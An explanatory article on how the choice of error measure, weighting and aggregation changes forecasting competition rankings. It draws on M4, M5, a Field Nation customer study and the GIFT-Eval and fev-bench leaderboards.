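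To see why absolute error leads to the median, imagine raising the forecast by one umbrella. The error grows by one if sales turn out lower than the forecast and shrinks by one if they turn out higher. Raising the forecast helps as long as higher sales are more likely than lower ones, so the best place to stop is the median. For squared error, the rate of change of the average error is

2 × (forecast − mean)

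which is zero when the forecast equals the mean.

The right summary depends on what the shop will use it for. If the shop orders a year's stock at once, it needs the mean, because it will sell about 52 × 30 = 1,560 umbrellas. Adding up 52 median forecasts gives only 520.

Nicolas Vandeput, who ran the 2024 VN1 competition on online shops' sales, used a score that discourages this kind of shortfall. The score, he explains in the same issue of Foresight, adds the size of the overall bias to the absolute error. Over many weeks like the one above, always forecasting 10 gives an absolute error of 20 and a bias of 20 below actual sales, for a total of 40. Always forecasting the mean, 30, gives an absolute error of 24 and no bias, so it now has the better score.

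Gneiting recommended that anyone asking for point forecasts either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a particular summary of the forecast distribution, such as the mean, and choose a measure that suits it.

### What this meant for M4 entrants

M4 took the first of these routes, since entrants knew that the organisers would combine sMAPE and MASE. Some designed their methods to do well on that score. Makridakis and colleagues report that the makers of the program Forecast Pro, who won on the weekly series, chose a performance indicator to match the competition's error measure and also reviewed and corrected doubtful forecasts by hand.

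This is legitimate, but the ranking then partly reflects how closely each team tailored its method to OWA. A program designed to forecast the mean is at a disadvantage regardless of how well it captures trends or seasonality.

A single line of code can create the disadvantage. Castle and colleagues forecast the logarithm of each series and converted the result back with the exponential function, without the usual bias correction. Roughly speaking, the plain conversion gives the median and the correction raises it to the mean. Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation of about 10%, a level that produced errors similar to those on M4's yearly series in their simulations. After six years, the mean would be about 3% higher than the median. Forecasting the mean would raise the average absolute error over the six years by about 0.5%. That difference is too small to have changed the winner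 of M4, but the entries in third, fourth and fifth place were only about 0.1% apart.

On most M4 series, sMAPE's bias is probably small, and nearly the same forecast should score best on sMAPE and MASE. sMAPE depends only on the ratio between the forecast and the actual value, so if the logarithm of the outcome varies symmetrically around its most likely value, the median is the best forecast under both measures. Castle and colleagues found that most M4 series have fairly stable percentage growth with occasional large shocks, which comes close to this condition. The large upward adjustments in their simulation came from series that vary symmetrically in units, not in percentages.

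Where the two measures do disagree, the best forecast for OWA depends on the series' past as well as on its future. Say that sales in some distant month will be 5, 50 or 100, with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%:

| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 92.1% |
| 100 | 48 | 85.7% |

If the average change in the training data is 5, the forecasts of 50 and 100 have MASE values of 7.6 and 9.6. This difference outweighs the one in sMAPE in the OWA formula, so 50 is better. If the average change is 20, the MASE values are 1.9 and 2.4, and 100 is better. A forecaster with the same beliefs about the future should therefore submit different numbers depending on how much the series moved in the past. The mix of training losses in N-BEATS was a practical way to handle this conflict between the two measures.

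Such cases are probably rare in M4, which left out intermittent sales. In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, Fildes still counted the choice of error measures among M4's weaker points, because the results of earlier competitions had always depended on the measure and the horizon.

### What a point forecast leaves out

Whether the umbrella shop's forecast is 10 or 30, it hides the fact that sales of 60 are quite likely. Some decisions depend mainly on such possibilities. Fry and Brundage gave the example of Google's data centres, which need enough capacity for sudden peaks in computing. The company builds for the 95th percentile of forecast demand or higher, a level that demand should exceed no more than 5% of the time. For some of these problems, they wrote, it is often more important to get the upper quantiles right than the point forecast. (A quantile is a level that the outcome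 stays below with a stated probability, so the 95th percentile is the 0.95 quantile.)

Suppose a missing server costs 19 times as much as an idle one. Adding a server then saves money on average as long as the chance of needing it is above 1 in 20, so the cheapest plan is to build for the 95th percentile of demand. If two services both have a median demand of 100 servers, but 95th percentiles of 110 and 180, the best point forecast under MASE is 100 for both, although the second service needs 70 more servers.

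### How M4 scored intervals

M4 invited entrants to submit a 95% prediction interval for each forecast. It ranked these intervals by the mean scaled interval score (MSIS), where lower is better. For an interval with lower limit L and upper limit U, each hidden step contributes

(U − L) + 40 × (distance by which the actual value falls outside the interval)

MSIS is the average of these contributions, divided by the average change in the training data, as in MASE. A wide interval therefore worsens the score every time, and a narrow one worsens it a lot when the actual value falls outside it.

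In the earlier example of yearly umbrella sales, the forecasts were 104, 106, 108 and 110, and the actual values were 96, 114, 112 and 130. The average change in the training data was 8. Three possible intervals around those forecasts score as follows:

| Interval | Width | Actual values outside | MSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast ± 16 | 32 | One, by 4 | 9.0 |
| Forecast ± 24 | 48 | None | 6.0 |
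| Forecast ± 40 | 80 | None | 10.0 |

With the narrowest interval, the single miss adds 160, which is more than the four widths together.

The factor of 40 encourages entrants to report what they believe. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the width and takes 40 off the penalty whenever the actual value is still above the limit. These two effects cancel on average when the chance of that is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds for the lower limit, so the interval with the best expected score leaves 5% of outcomes outside, as a 95% interval should.

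The University of Nicosia also published how far each entry's coverage was from 95%. Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside the intervals. It is easy to interpret but would make a poor ranking score, because an entrant could reach exactly 95% by submitting extremely wide intervals for 95% of the forecasts and very narrow ones for the rest.

### How good the intervals were

Forecasters had known for decades that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow. Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) checked this in *Confidence intervals*, using the 1,001 series of the 1982 competition. About as many values fell outside the intervals as theory predicts in the data used to fit the models, but many more did in the forecast period, for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. One reason is that standard formulas usually assume the model is correct and will stay correct.

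Fry and Brundage wrote that many off-the-shelf programs still had this fault in 2019. At Google they often relied on backtesting, which means forecasting past periods and checking how far off the forecasts were.

The leading M4 entries did much better. Smyl's hybrid came first for both point forecasts and intervals. The University of Nicosia announced that Smyl's method and the runner-up were the first it knew of to specify 95% intervals correctly, without considerably underestimating the uncertainty.

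Entries further down the ranking also placed similarly for point forecasts and intervals. The fifth-placed entry, which Fiorucci and Louzada describe in *GROEC* (2020), was also fifth for intervals. The sixth-placed entry, which Petropoulos and Svetunkov describe in *A simple combination of univariate models* (2020), was sixth for intervals and also used the median for the interval limits. This may not hold for other data, since the Field Nation study found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of ranking.

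Combining also seems to improve intervals in general. The editorial by Makridakis and colleagues cites an analysis by Grushka-Cockayne and Jose, who found that combined intervals were better than those of individual M4 entries.

Third place went to Castle and colleagues, even though their intervals aimed for 90% coverage and not the 95% that M4 scored. They revised the calculation after the competition:

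| | Submitted | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Intended coverage | 90% | 95% |
| Average distance from intended coverage | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| MSIS | 15.18 | 13.31 |
| OWA of the point forecasts | 0.865 | 0.864 |

MSIS fell by 12% while OWA hardly changed, so two methods can look identical in M4's main ranking even if one describes uncertainty much better. Part of the improvement came from targeting 95% intervals instead of 90%. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, a perfect 90% interval has an MSIS about 6% higher than a perfect 95% interval. The rest probably came from the new formula, which allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters and widens the intervals for some frequencies. The test values were public by the time of the revision, so the revised score of 13.31 can't be compared fairly with the other entries' scores.

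In their closing paper, Makridakis and colleagues called the precision of the top two entries' uncertainty estimates "phenomenal", which is a stronger claim than one test can support. Average coverage can look right when intervals are too wide for some series and too narrow for others. For example, Castle and colleagues' revised 90% intervals were slightly too wide for monthly data and slightly too narrow for hourly data. Coverage also varied from one test stretch to another, perhaps more than they had expected, and M4 used only one stretch per series. The low MSIS of Smyl's entry is better evidence than its coverage, because MSIS also takes account of the width of each interval and the size of each miss.

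### Long-horizon benchmarks

Since 2021, many papers on neural forecasting have used a different kind of benchmark, modelled on the one in the paper on a network called Informer. Researchers test a model on a few shared datasets, such as readings from electricity transformers, at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and report the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE). In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) argue that this has turned research into a contest for tiny reductions in these two measures, and ask what has improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003.

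To illustrate the usual style of reporting, they print results for three unnamed methods from 2025. Two of them compare like this on one of the transformer datasets:

| Steps ahead | MSE, method A | MSE, method B | MAE, method A | MAE, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.349 |
| 192 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.372 |
| 336 | 0.381 | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.395 |
| 720 | 0.439 | 0.466 | 0.439 | 0.431 |

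Method A has the lower squared error and method B the lower absolute error at every horizon, so which method is more accurate depends on the error measure. The rankings would differ in this way if A's forecasts were closer to the mean and B's to the median, perhaps because their developers trained them on different losses.

The paper's main criticism is that both measures compare forecasts and actual values one step at a time and so ignore the shape of a series. For example, if umbrella sales over four weeks are 10, 10, 60 and 10, a forecast of 10, 60, 10 and 10 has the peak a week early and is off by 50 in two weeks. A flat forecast of 10 every week is off by 50 in only one, so it scores better on both MSE and MAE. Yet a shop that followed the first forecast would have had the 50 extra umbrellas in stock when sales peaked in the third week.

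Besides numerical accuracy, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto would assess whether a forecast preserves trends, seasonal patterns and changes of regime, and whether it helps with a particular decision. They also want researchers to look at errors window by window, not only at the average, since a few windows with sudden jumps can dominate the average. They show this for several models by plotting each one's worst, typical and best windows on the transformer data.

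Their account of the problem is more convincing than their solution. The paper does not test whether models that score well on structure lead to better decisions. It is also hard to say in advance which structure matters. They suggest that a model may be right to smooth over an abrupt change if the change is an anomaly, but if the change turns out to be permanent, the smooth forecast is wrong. A forecast with a perfect seasonal shape but twice the right level is useless for ordering stock.

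M4 is less open to this criticism. It used 100,000 series instead of a handful of datasets, and it also ranked prediction intervals. MASE is one of the measures that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto recommend for numerical accuracy. But OWA also scores each time step separately, so a flat forecast in M4 could beat one that put a peak in the wrong month.

### The case for a shared measure

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto concede that standard measures have made results easier to compare. Makridakis and colleagues defend the M competitions for their openness, objectivity and 40-year record. Keeping sMAPE from M3 to M4 gave researchers a familiar target. Petropoulos admits in the special issue's editorial, which he co-wrote, that he celebrated when a method finally beat Theta's sMAPE of 13.85% on the monthly M3 series.

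Fixing the measure in advance also stops teams from choosing the one on which their method does best. Otherwise, one team could claim first place for method A and another for method B.

These are good reasons for choosing one score and announcing it early, but they do not favour sMAPE in particular. MASE alone would have made the entries just as comparable, and entrants would have known to forecast the median. The best argument for keeping sMAPE was continuity with M3.

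M4's organisers published the forecasts, so anyone can score the 2018 entries by squared error, but that ranking would penalise teams for aiming at the measure the organisers had announced. A company choosing a method can instead rerun the leading programs on its own data and judge them by what forecast errors would cost it. For example, a shop that loses a customer whenever it runs out of umbrellas should compare the programs on an upper quantile of demand, even if that reverses their order on OWA.

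## How averaging over series changes the winner

M4's overall score gives every series the same weight, so the 48,000 monthly series count for 48% of it and the 414 hourly ones for 0.4%. If each frequency had counted equally, a combination of statistical methods would have beaten Smyl's hybrid. N-BEATS has a lower average sMAPE than Smyl's method at every frequency, so it would stay ahead of Smyl's method on that measure however the frequencies were weighted. Outside M4, the choice of what to average can matter much more. At one company, a forecasting method came second when researchers scored the company's total and third from last when they scored its customers one by one.

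### How much each frequency counts

Castle and colleagues expected the yearly, quarterly and monthly series to dominate M4's results. Each group's share of the average error depends on the size of its errors as well as its number of series. Yearly series are only 23% of the collection but account for 48% of Naïve2's average MASE (0.23 × 3.974 = 0.914, out of 1.912), while monthly series account for 27%. On sMAPE, monthly series account for 51% of Smyl's average error and yearly series for 27%. A method that is especially good at yearly data therefore improves its OWA mainly through the MASE half.

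The combined N-BEATS ensemble has an average sMAPE 0.239 points lower than Smyl's. The results that Oreshkin and colleagues list by frequency show where this gain comes from:

| Group | Share of series | Smyl's sMAPE | N-BEATS's sMAPE | Difference | Difference × share | Part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23% | 13.176 | 12.913 | 0.263 | 0.060 | 25% |
| Quarterly | 24% | 9.679 | 9.213 | 0.466 | 0.112 | 47% |
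| Monthly | 48% | 12.126 | 12.024 | 0.102 | 0.049 | 20% |
| Other | 5% | 4.014 | 3.643 | 0.371 | 0.019 | 8% |

Almost half of N-BEATS's gain comes from quarterly series, which are less than a quarter of the data. Monthly series contribute only a fifth, because N-BEATS did worse on the microeconomic and macroeconomic ones.

### N-BEATS and Smyl under other weights

Counting each series once is not the only reasonable choice. For M3, Oreshkin and colleagues counted each forecast once, so a monthly series with 18 steps had three times the weight of a yearly series with six. Other options are to give equal weight to the four groups in the table, or to all six frequencies. These are the average sMAPE errors on M4 under each rule:

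| What counts equally | Smyl | N-BEATS | N-BEATS's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecast | 11.40 | 11.20 | 1.8% |
| Each series (M4's rule) | 11.37 | 11.14 | 2.1% |
| Each of four groups | 9.75 | 9.45 | 3.1% |
| Each of six frequencies | 9.22 | 8.58 | 7.0% |

N-BEATS is ahead at each frequency, so it wins however the frequencies are weighted. It also leads in each of the six subject areas, by 0.06 points for microeconomic series and by 0.23 to 0.36 points for the others.

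Which method leads is more certain than the size of its lead. In the last row of the table, weekly and hourly series account for 74% of the lead, although M4 has only 773 of them. The 7.0% figure is therefore a poor guide to results on most of the collection.

### The competition's entries under equal weights

The ranking of the 2018 entries is more sensitive to how the series are averaged. Izaskun Mallona (2026), in *M4 forecasting competition*, rescored the top 25 entries on sMAPE and MASE, weighting all six frequencies equally. The third-placed entry, a weighted combination of statistical methods, moved to first. The official runner-up stayed second, and Smyl dropped from first to third.

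Castle and colleagues, who had finished outside the official top eight, came fourth. Their sMAPE is 4.8% higher than Smyl's when averaged over series, but only about 0.2% higher when averaged over the six frequencies, because they did better on weekly series (6.73 against 7.82), hourly series (8.91 against 9.33) and, slightly, on daily series.

Mallona also left out one frequency at a time. Removing the hourly series changed the order most, moving one entry by 13 places. The new winner stayed first in five of the six runs. N-BEATS was not in the comparison, so the results don't establish which method would come first overall with equal weights. Hong observed that the ranking of entries by their prediction intervals differs notably between frequencies.

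Entrants knew that yearly, quarterly and monthly series carried almost all the weight. With different weights, Smyl would probably have spent more time on the other series, so it would be unfair to call this ranking the true one.

Still, reweighting is a useful check on the organisers' findings. Combinations do well under either weighting. Pure machine learning also does poorly under both, since its best entry was less accurate than the winner and the runner-up in each of the four groups. But a hybrid is no longer the most accurate method after reweighting, because its win depended on how many series of each frequency the organisers happened to include.

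A method can also win on average and still lose on many series. In M5, the winning entry's score was 22.4% better than that of the best exponential smoothing benchmark. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, compared the two methods on each series and found that the winner had the lower squared error on only 58.5% of the series. On 19.3%, the benchmark beat all top five entries. M5's overall ranking therefore tells a shop little about which method will best forecast a particular product.

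### One company's total and its customers

Averaging errors over series is different from adding up the series and scoring the total. Suppose two shops each sell 100 umbrellas:

| | Forecast for shop 1 | Forecast for shop 2 | Average error per shop | Error for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 120 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Method B | 110 | 110 | 10 | 20 |

Method B is better for each shop, but method A is better for the total because its errors cancel.

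In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) measured how much this matters in a real business. Both work for Field Nation, an American marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site jobs. Their data are the monthly value of completed work for each customer from January 2021 to July 2026. Of 5,779 customers, 1,887 had enough history for the test.

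They compared 25 methods, including exponential smoothing, methods designed for occasional sales, neural networks and six time series foundation models. One of the 25 is the method the company actually uses, which takes the value from the same month a year earlier and adjusts it for recent growth. All methods forecast six months ahead from several origins:

| | Market total | Single customers |
|---|---|---|
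| Series | 1 | 1,887 |
| Origins | 22 | 8 |
| Methods | 19 | 25 |
| Rank of the company's method | 2nd | 23rd |
| Methods significantly better than it | 0 | 19 |

The columns differ in more than the unit of analysis. Methods that learn from many series cannot run on a single total, and the researchers used different error measures for the two rankings. They therefore repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and eight forecast origins. The company's method came 17th on single customers and again came second on the total. It rose to first on the total when the researchers used the same error measure as for customers.

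Large customers' greater influence on the total explains only a small part of the reversal. When Islam and Mohammed weighted each customer by its average monthly value, the company's method rose only from 23rd to 20th. Most of the reversal must therefore come from errors and fluctuations that cancel in the total. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, compared with 32% for the median customer. Because the total is smoother, last year's value predicts it well, but it predicts customers with erratic orders poorly.

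Outsiders cannot check these results because the data are private, and the company approved the publication. But the main finding is unflattering to the company's own method, so bias in its favour is unlikely to explain it.

### From the total to ever smaller groups

To see where the reversal happens, Islam and Mohammed divided all 5,779 customers into groups by size and scored the 19 methods on each group's total. These are the ranks of the company's method under two error measures. WAPE is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values. RMSSE is like MASE but squares the errors before averaging and then takes the square root.

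| Groups | Customers per group | Rank on median WAPE | Rank on mean RMSSE | Smooth group totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 | 57% |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 | 51% |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 | 50% |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 27% |

Most of the fall in rank happened at the first split, when each group still contained over a thousand customers. Grouping by size made that drop larger because it put the few large accounts together. With random groups, the rank on WAPE fell more gradually, from 2 to 6, then 10, 15 and 16.

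The ranks on the undivided total are not very reliable, because with a single series a few unusual months can change the order of the methods. The company's method came first, second or fifth, depending on the error measure and the forecast origins.

### Four summaries, three winners

Even among single customers, the winner depends on how the results are summarised:

| Summary | Best method | DeepAR | TimesFM 2.5 | IMAPA |
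|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean RMSSE | DeepAR | 0.806 | 0.831 | 0.838 |
| Median RMSSE | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.557 |
| Mean MASE | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.975 |
| Mean rank | IMAPA | 10.44 | 10.43 | 10.33 |

DeepAR is a neural network trained on all the customers together, TimesFM 2.5 is one of the foundation models, and IMAPA is a method for forecasting occasional sales. The differences are mostly small, though DeepAR's lead on mean RMSSE is larger. DeepAR needs more history than the other two, so it skipped about 10% of the forecasts. Those were for customers with short records, which may be harder to forecast, so the comparison could favour DeepAR.

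The winner also varies with the customers' buying patterns. Islam and Mohammed sorted customers by how often they buy and how much the amounts vary:

| Pattern | Share of the test | Best method | Rank of the company's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth: frequent, steady amounts | 35% | N-HiTS | 22nd |
| Erratic: frequent, variable amounts | 37% | DeepAR | 23rd |
| Intermittent: occasional, steady amounts | 5% | IMAPA | 24th |
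| Lumpy: occasional, variable amounts | 22% | DeepAR | 24th |

DeepAR ranks first overall but in only two of the four groups. For a company with mostly intermittent customers, IMAPA is the first method to consider, although that result is based on few forecasts. The company's own method does badly in every group, so it would do badly with any mix of the four.

### Pooling errors in significance tests

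Islam and Mohammed used a Diebold–Mariano test to check whether each method's errors differed from those of the company's method by more than chance would explain. No method was significantly better than the company's on the market total, but 19 were significantly better on single customers.

Part of this contrast comes from the amount of data. The test used 126 monthly errors for the total and 66,068 for the customers. If the errors were independent, the larger number would by itself make the standard error of the average difference about 23 times smaller. Finding no significant differences on the total is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally good there.

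A slow month affects many customers, so their errors in that month are not independent. The researchers therefore averaged the differences within each calendar month and reran the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods were still significantly better, so the result for customers does not depend on treating thousands of related errors as independent.

The test and the ranking can also order two methods differently. LightGBM, which uses gradient-boosted trees, has a lower average RMSSE than the company's method (0.908 against 1.090), yet it was significantly worse in the test. The ranking averages one RMSSE for each customer and origin, whereas the test pools the monthly errors directly. If a paper reports only that a difference is "significant", readers can't tell which of these averages it refers to.

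### Rankings of prediction intervals

Islam and Mohammed also built prediction intervals from each method's past errors and scored them with M4's interval score. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the methods' ranking on intervals matched their ranking on point forecasts. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The correlation was 0.39 over all customers, 0.61 for smooth customers and 0.02 for intermittent ones. The method with the best point forecasts ranked 11th for intervals. For this company, choosing a method by its point forecasts would be a poor way to get good intervals, especially for customers who buy occasionally.

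The weak agreement may be specific to Field Nation. When the researchers repeated the analysis on M5 data, the correlation was 0.89, both with seven similar methods and with a more varied set of 12. They have not found the cause of the difference.

### The same test on M5 and tourism data

M5's data are public, so they allow a better check of the reversal itself. Islam and Mohammed added up the daily Walmart sales by month and compared seven simple methods, including one of the same kind as the company's. That method ranked first on total sales but last on sales of single products in single shops, where all six others were significantly better.

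With five foundation models added, it ranked second of 12 on the total and last again on single products. FlowState, a foundation model, was best on the total, and a simple damped smoothing method was best on single products.

A third test used 304 monthly series of Australian tourism. The method again ranked first on the national total. It also ranked last again on the separate series, but only one of the six other methods did significantly better. Tourism series are already smooth and seasonal, so adding them up removes less irregular variation. The smaller number of series does not explain the result, because at least three methods did significantly better when the researchers cut M5 down to 304 series.

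These repeats support the claim that the level of aggregation can reverse a ranking, but they do not show that simple methods generally win on totals. In the M5 competition itself, machine learning entries had their largest lead on total sales. Islam and Mohammed point out that those entries included strong models trained across many series, which their own M5 test lacked. The best method for a total therefore depends on which methods are compared.

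### How stable M5's ranking is

M4 counts every series equally, but M5 weighted them by sales value. It has 12 levels, from total sales down to single products in single shops, and the weight of a series is

weight = (1 / 12) × (sales value of the series / total sales value)

The sales values within each level add up to the same total, so each level gets a twelfth of the weight. The single series for total sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 bottom-level series combined.

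Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, tested how far the resulting order of the entries depends on the particular products. They randomly split the bottom series into two halves, rebuilt the totals, and ranked the same entries on each half. They repeated this for 76 splits and averaged the rank correlations:

| Scoring rule | Top 5 entries | Top 10 | Top 50 |
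|---|---|---|---|
| M5's official score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Average error in dollars, weighted over the levels | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| RMSSE, every series counting equally | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With only five entries, swapping first and second lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, while the same swap among 50 entries hardly changes it. But 0.29 is low even for five entries, and the result for 50 entries also suggests that the ranking is unstable. Each half contained more than 15,000 products, so a large number of series does not guarantee a stable ranking if a few of them have much of the weight.

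Hewamalage and colleagues also compared how the top 50 entries ranked in the first and last 14 days of M5's test period. Under the official score, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.14. The longer horizon may explain some of this low correlation, since a method that forecasts well one week ahead may do badly four weeks ahead. But it cannot explain all of it, because the correlation was 0.74 at the level of single products.

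M4's rule is close to the last row of the table, which suggests that its ranking would change little with a new sample of similar series, though a different test period could still change it. Castle and colleagues forecast M4's yearly series one step ahead from 12 successive origins and found that the ranking of simple methods sometimes changed. The scores varied about as much from one origin to the next as they did on M3, although M4 has 23,000 yearly series and M3 only 645.

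A score needs more than stability to be useful. Hewamalage and colleagues note that ranking methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable. In a realistic example they give, sMAPE produces an almost perfectly stable ranking on single products in M5, yet every method could improve its score by always forecasting zero, because so many of the actual values are zero.

As a compromise, they propose giving totals some extra weight, but less than M5 did. In a test with only the top and bottom levels, the ranking of the 50 best entries stayed nearly as stable when the total received about 5% of the weight, which is still about 1,500 times the weight of an average product.

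### When one type of series fills half a benchmark

Newer benchmarks have the same problem with their mix of series. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts series into eight types by whether their trend, seasonality and forecastability (defined as 1 minus spectral entropy) are high or low. In GIFT-Eval, a benchmark widely used for foundation models, 50.7% of the series belong to one type, which is low on all three.

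Xue and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese payments company Ant Group, built an alternative from records of computer traffic at its Alipay service. They chose about 160 series of each type, 1,290 in total. They also propose reporting two averages, one that weights every series equally and one that weights every type equally.

Their results by type show how much the mix could matter. Crossformer is a neural network trained on the Alipay data, and Chronos-2 is a foundation model used without further training. Averaging their absolute errors over the types gives:

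| Types of series | Crossformer | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four types with high seasonality | 0.240 | 0.237 |
| Four types with low seasonality | 0.326 | 0.395 |
| All eight types | 0.283 | 0.316 |

Chronos-2 is slightly better on each of the highly seasonal types and worse on each of the others. If the series in each group were spread evenly over its four types, Chronos-2 would come first only if more than 96% of all the series were highly seasonal. A different mix of series is therefore unlikely to change which of these two models wins, although the size of the lead depends strongly on the mix.

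The imbalance in GIFT-Eval is a good reason to report results by type, but it does not show that the benchmark's ranking is wrong. A type with half of the series gets half of the weight if every series counts equally, but it may get a different share if the score averages over datasets. Xue and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.865 between the ranking on their balanced data and the ranking on an older, very unbalanced group of test sets.

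Weighting the eight types equally is also a choice, and few companies have series spread evenly across them. The boundaries between high and low are somewhat arbitrary too. For a company whose series are mostly irregular and hard to forecast, GIFT-Eval's mix may be more relevant.

### The case for an overall average

A company with thousands of dissimilar series may not have time to choose a method for each. It then needs a single method that works well across all of them, and averaging the error over the series is a sensible way to find it.

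Field Nation's data support this argument. The company's rule tests the methods on each customer's past and averages the forecasts of the best three. Always using the company's old method gave an RMSSE of 0.946, and choosing the best single method for each customer and origin with hindsight would have given 0.540. The rule achieved 0.724, which closes 55% of the gap between the old method and the hindsight choice. Using DeepAR for every customer with enough history closed 52%. Choosing separately for each customer was therefore only slightly better than using DeepAR, the winner of the overall table.

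The average does have to reflect the company's own series. The University of Nicosia published M4's results by frequency and subject area, so a company can apply its own weights. Say that 80% of an umbrella chain's series are weekly and 20% are monthly. These are the average sMAPE errors with M4's weights and with the chain's:

| | M4's mix | The chain's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 11.37 | 8.68 |
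| Castle and colleagues | 11.92 | 7.94 |
| N-BEATS | 11.14 | 7.30 |

The chain should prefer the entry by Castle and colleagues to Smyl's, although Smyl's ranks higher on M4's overall score. N-BEATS is best in both columns. However, reweighting corrects only the mix of frequencies, and M4's 359 weekly series may behave quite differently from umbrella sales.

The chain would also need to decide whether series with large sales should count for more. For a budget, an error of 1,000 umbrellas matters more than an error of ten, so weighting by value makes sense. Equal weights may be better for keeping every shop in stock. If a few large series dominate the average, the chain should check that the same method wins in several periods before relying on that method.

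## How small a difference a ranking can detect

A ranking gives every entry its own place, even when chance could easily have produced the difference between two scores. On GIFT-Eval, a leaderboard for time series foundation models, neighbours in the top ten typically differ by 0.91 rank places, but the benchmark has too few datasets to reliably detect differences smaller than about 6.8. M4 has enough series to detect much smaller differences, although its results apply only to series like those it contains.

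Suppose a researcher tests two methods on 25 umbrella shops, and method A's error is on average 2 umbrellas lower than method B's. If the difference varies between shops with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the average is 10 / √25 = 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 6, so method B could still be better. With 400 shops and the same average difference and standard deviation, the interval would run from about 1 to 3.

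### Significance tests of M3

The M3 organisers published average errors without significance tests. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, added them. They compared each method with the best one and with the average. R-bloggers' *Accuracy of forecasting methods* describes an equivalent procedure, the Nemenyi test. It ranks the methods on each series, averages the ranks and puts a confidence interval around each average. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

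q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of series, and q is a constant that grows slowly with k. For M4's 61 methods and 100,000 series, q is about 4.1, so a difference of about 0.3 rank places would be detectable if the series were independent.

Koning and colleagues found that some M3 methods were significantly better than others and that complex methods were not more accurate than simple ones. But they thought the evidence did not prove one of M3's main conclusions, that a combination of methods is more accurate than the individual methods in it.

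Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, replied that the test addressed a different claim from the M3 organisers'. The organisers had found that the combination's error was 4.7% lower than that of the typical method in it, whereas the test compared the combination with the best of those methods. Forecasters seldom know in advance which method will be best, so the organisers' comparison is more useful to them. Armstrong also listed 30 earlier studies, in which the combination's error was on average 12.5% lower than that of the typical component.

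Armstrong's defence of combining is convincing, but he goes much further and urges researchers never to use significance tests when reporting findings. He recommends effect sizes and confidence intervals instead, which are more informative because they show how large a difference is. However, a confidence interval needs a standard error just as a test does, so researchers still have to decide which of their observations are independent.

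### Shared shocks and the N-BEATS tests

The paired t-tests in the N-BEATS paper treat M4's series as independent, although a recession can make one method more accurate than another on thousands of series at once. If the differences between two methods' errors on N series have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the true standard error of the mean difference is √(1 + (N − 1)ρ) times the one the t-test uses.

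The 10,975 monthly microeconomic series, on which Smyl's method did significantly better, show how much this could matter:

| Average correlation | Difference divided by its standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 |
| 0.001 | 2.9 |
| 0.002 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 |

Significance at the 99% level requires about 2.6, so an average correlation of just 0.0013 would remove it.

The actual correlation may be lower or higher than that. A shock that raises both methods' errors equally does not change the difference between them, and M4's series end at different times. Researchers could check this by grouping the series by end date and calculating the standard error from the group averages, much as Islam and Mohammed did with calendar months. Without such a check, the t-tests are good evidence that N-BEATS would keep its lead on more M4 series from the same periods, but weaker evidence that it would do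 so in other years.

### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

Foundation models are meant to forecast many kinds of data, so newer leaderboards test them on many datasets. *GIFT-EVAL* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with 144,000 series and 97 configurations, each combining a dataset, a frequency and a horizon. For most datasets, the test uses the final 10% of the data and several forecast origins.

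Salesforce, where GIFT-Eval's creators worked, counts 28 datasets in the benchmark. The GIFT-Eval paper lists 23, probably because it treats M4 as one dataset instead of six. GIFT-Eval includes almost all of M4, which supplies 69% of the benchmark's series but only six of its 97 configurations.

GIFT-Eval ranks all entries on each configuration by MASE and then averages the ranks. It had 128 entries on 7 September 2026 and 170 by 13 November. *TW3Cast* (2026), which describes one of the entries, dates every leaderboard position it reports because the leaderboard keeps changing.

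Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, assembled 100 tasks from 96 datasets. Of these tasks, 46 include explanatory variables, which M4 and GIFT-Eval lack. The benchmark summarises the results in two ways. The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, counting each task separately. The skill score is

1 − geometric mean of (model's error / seasonal naive forecast's error)

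With a geometric mean, halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. These are some of the results for point forecasts:

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 76.1% | 30.2% |
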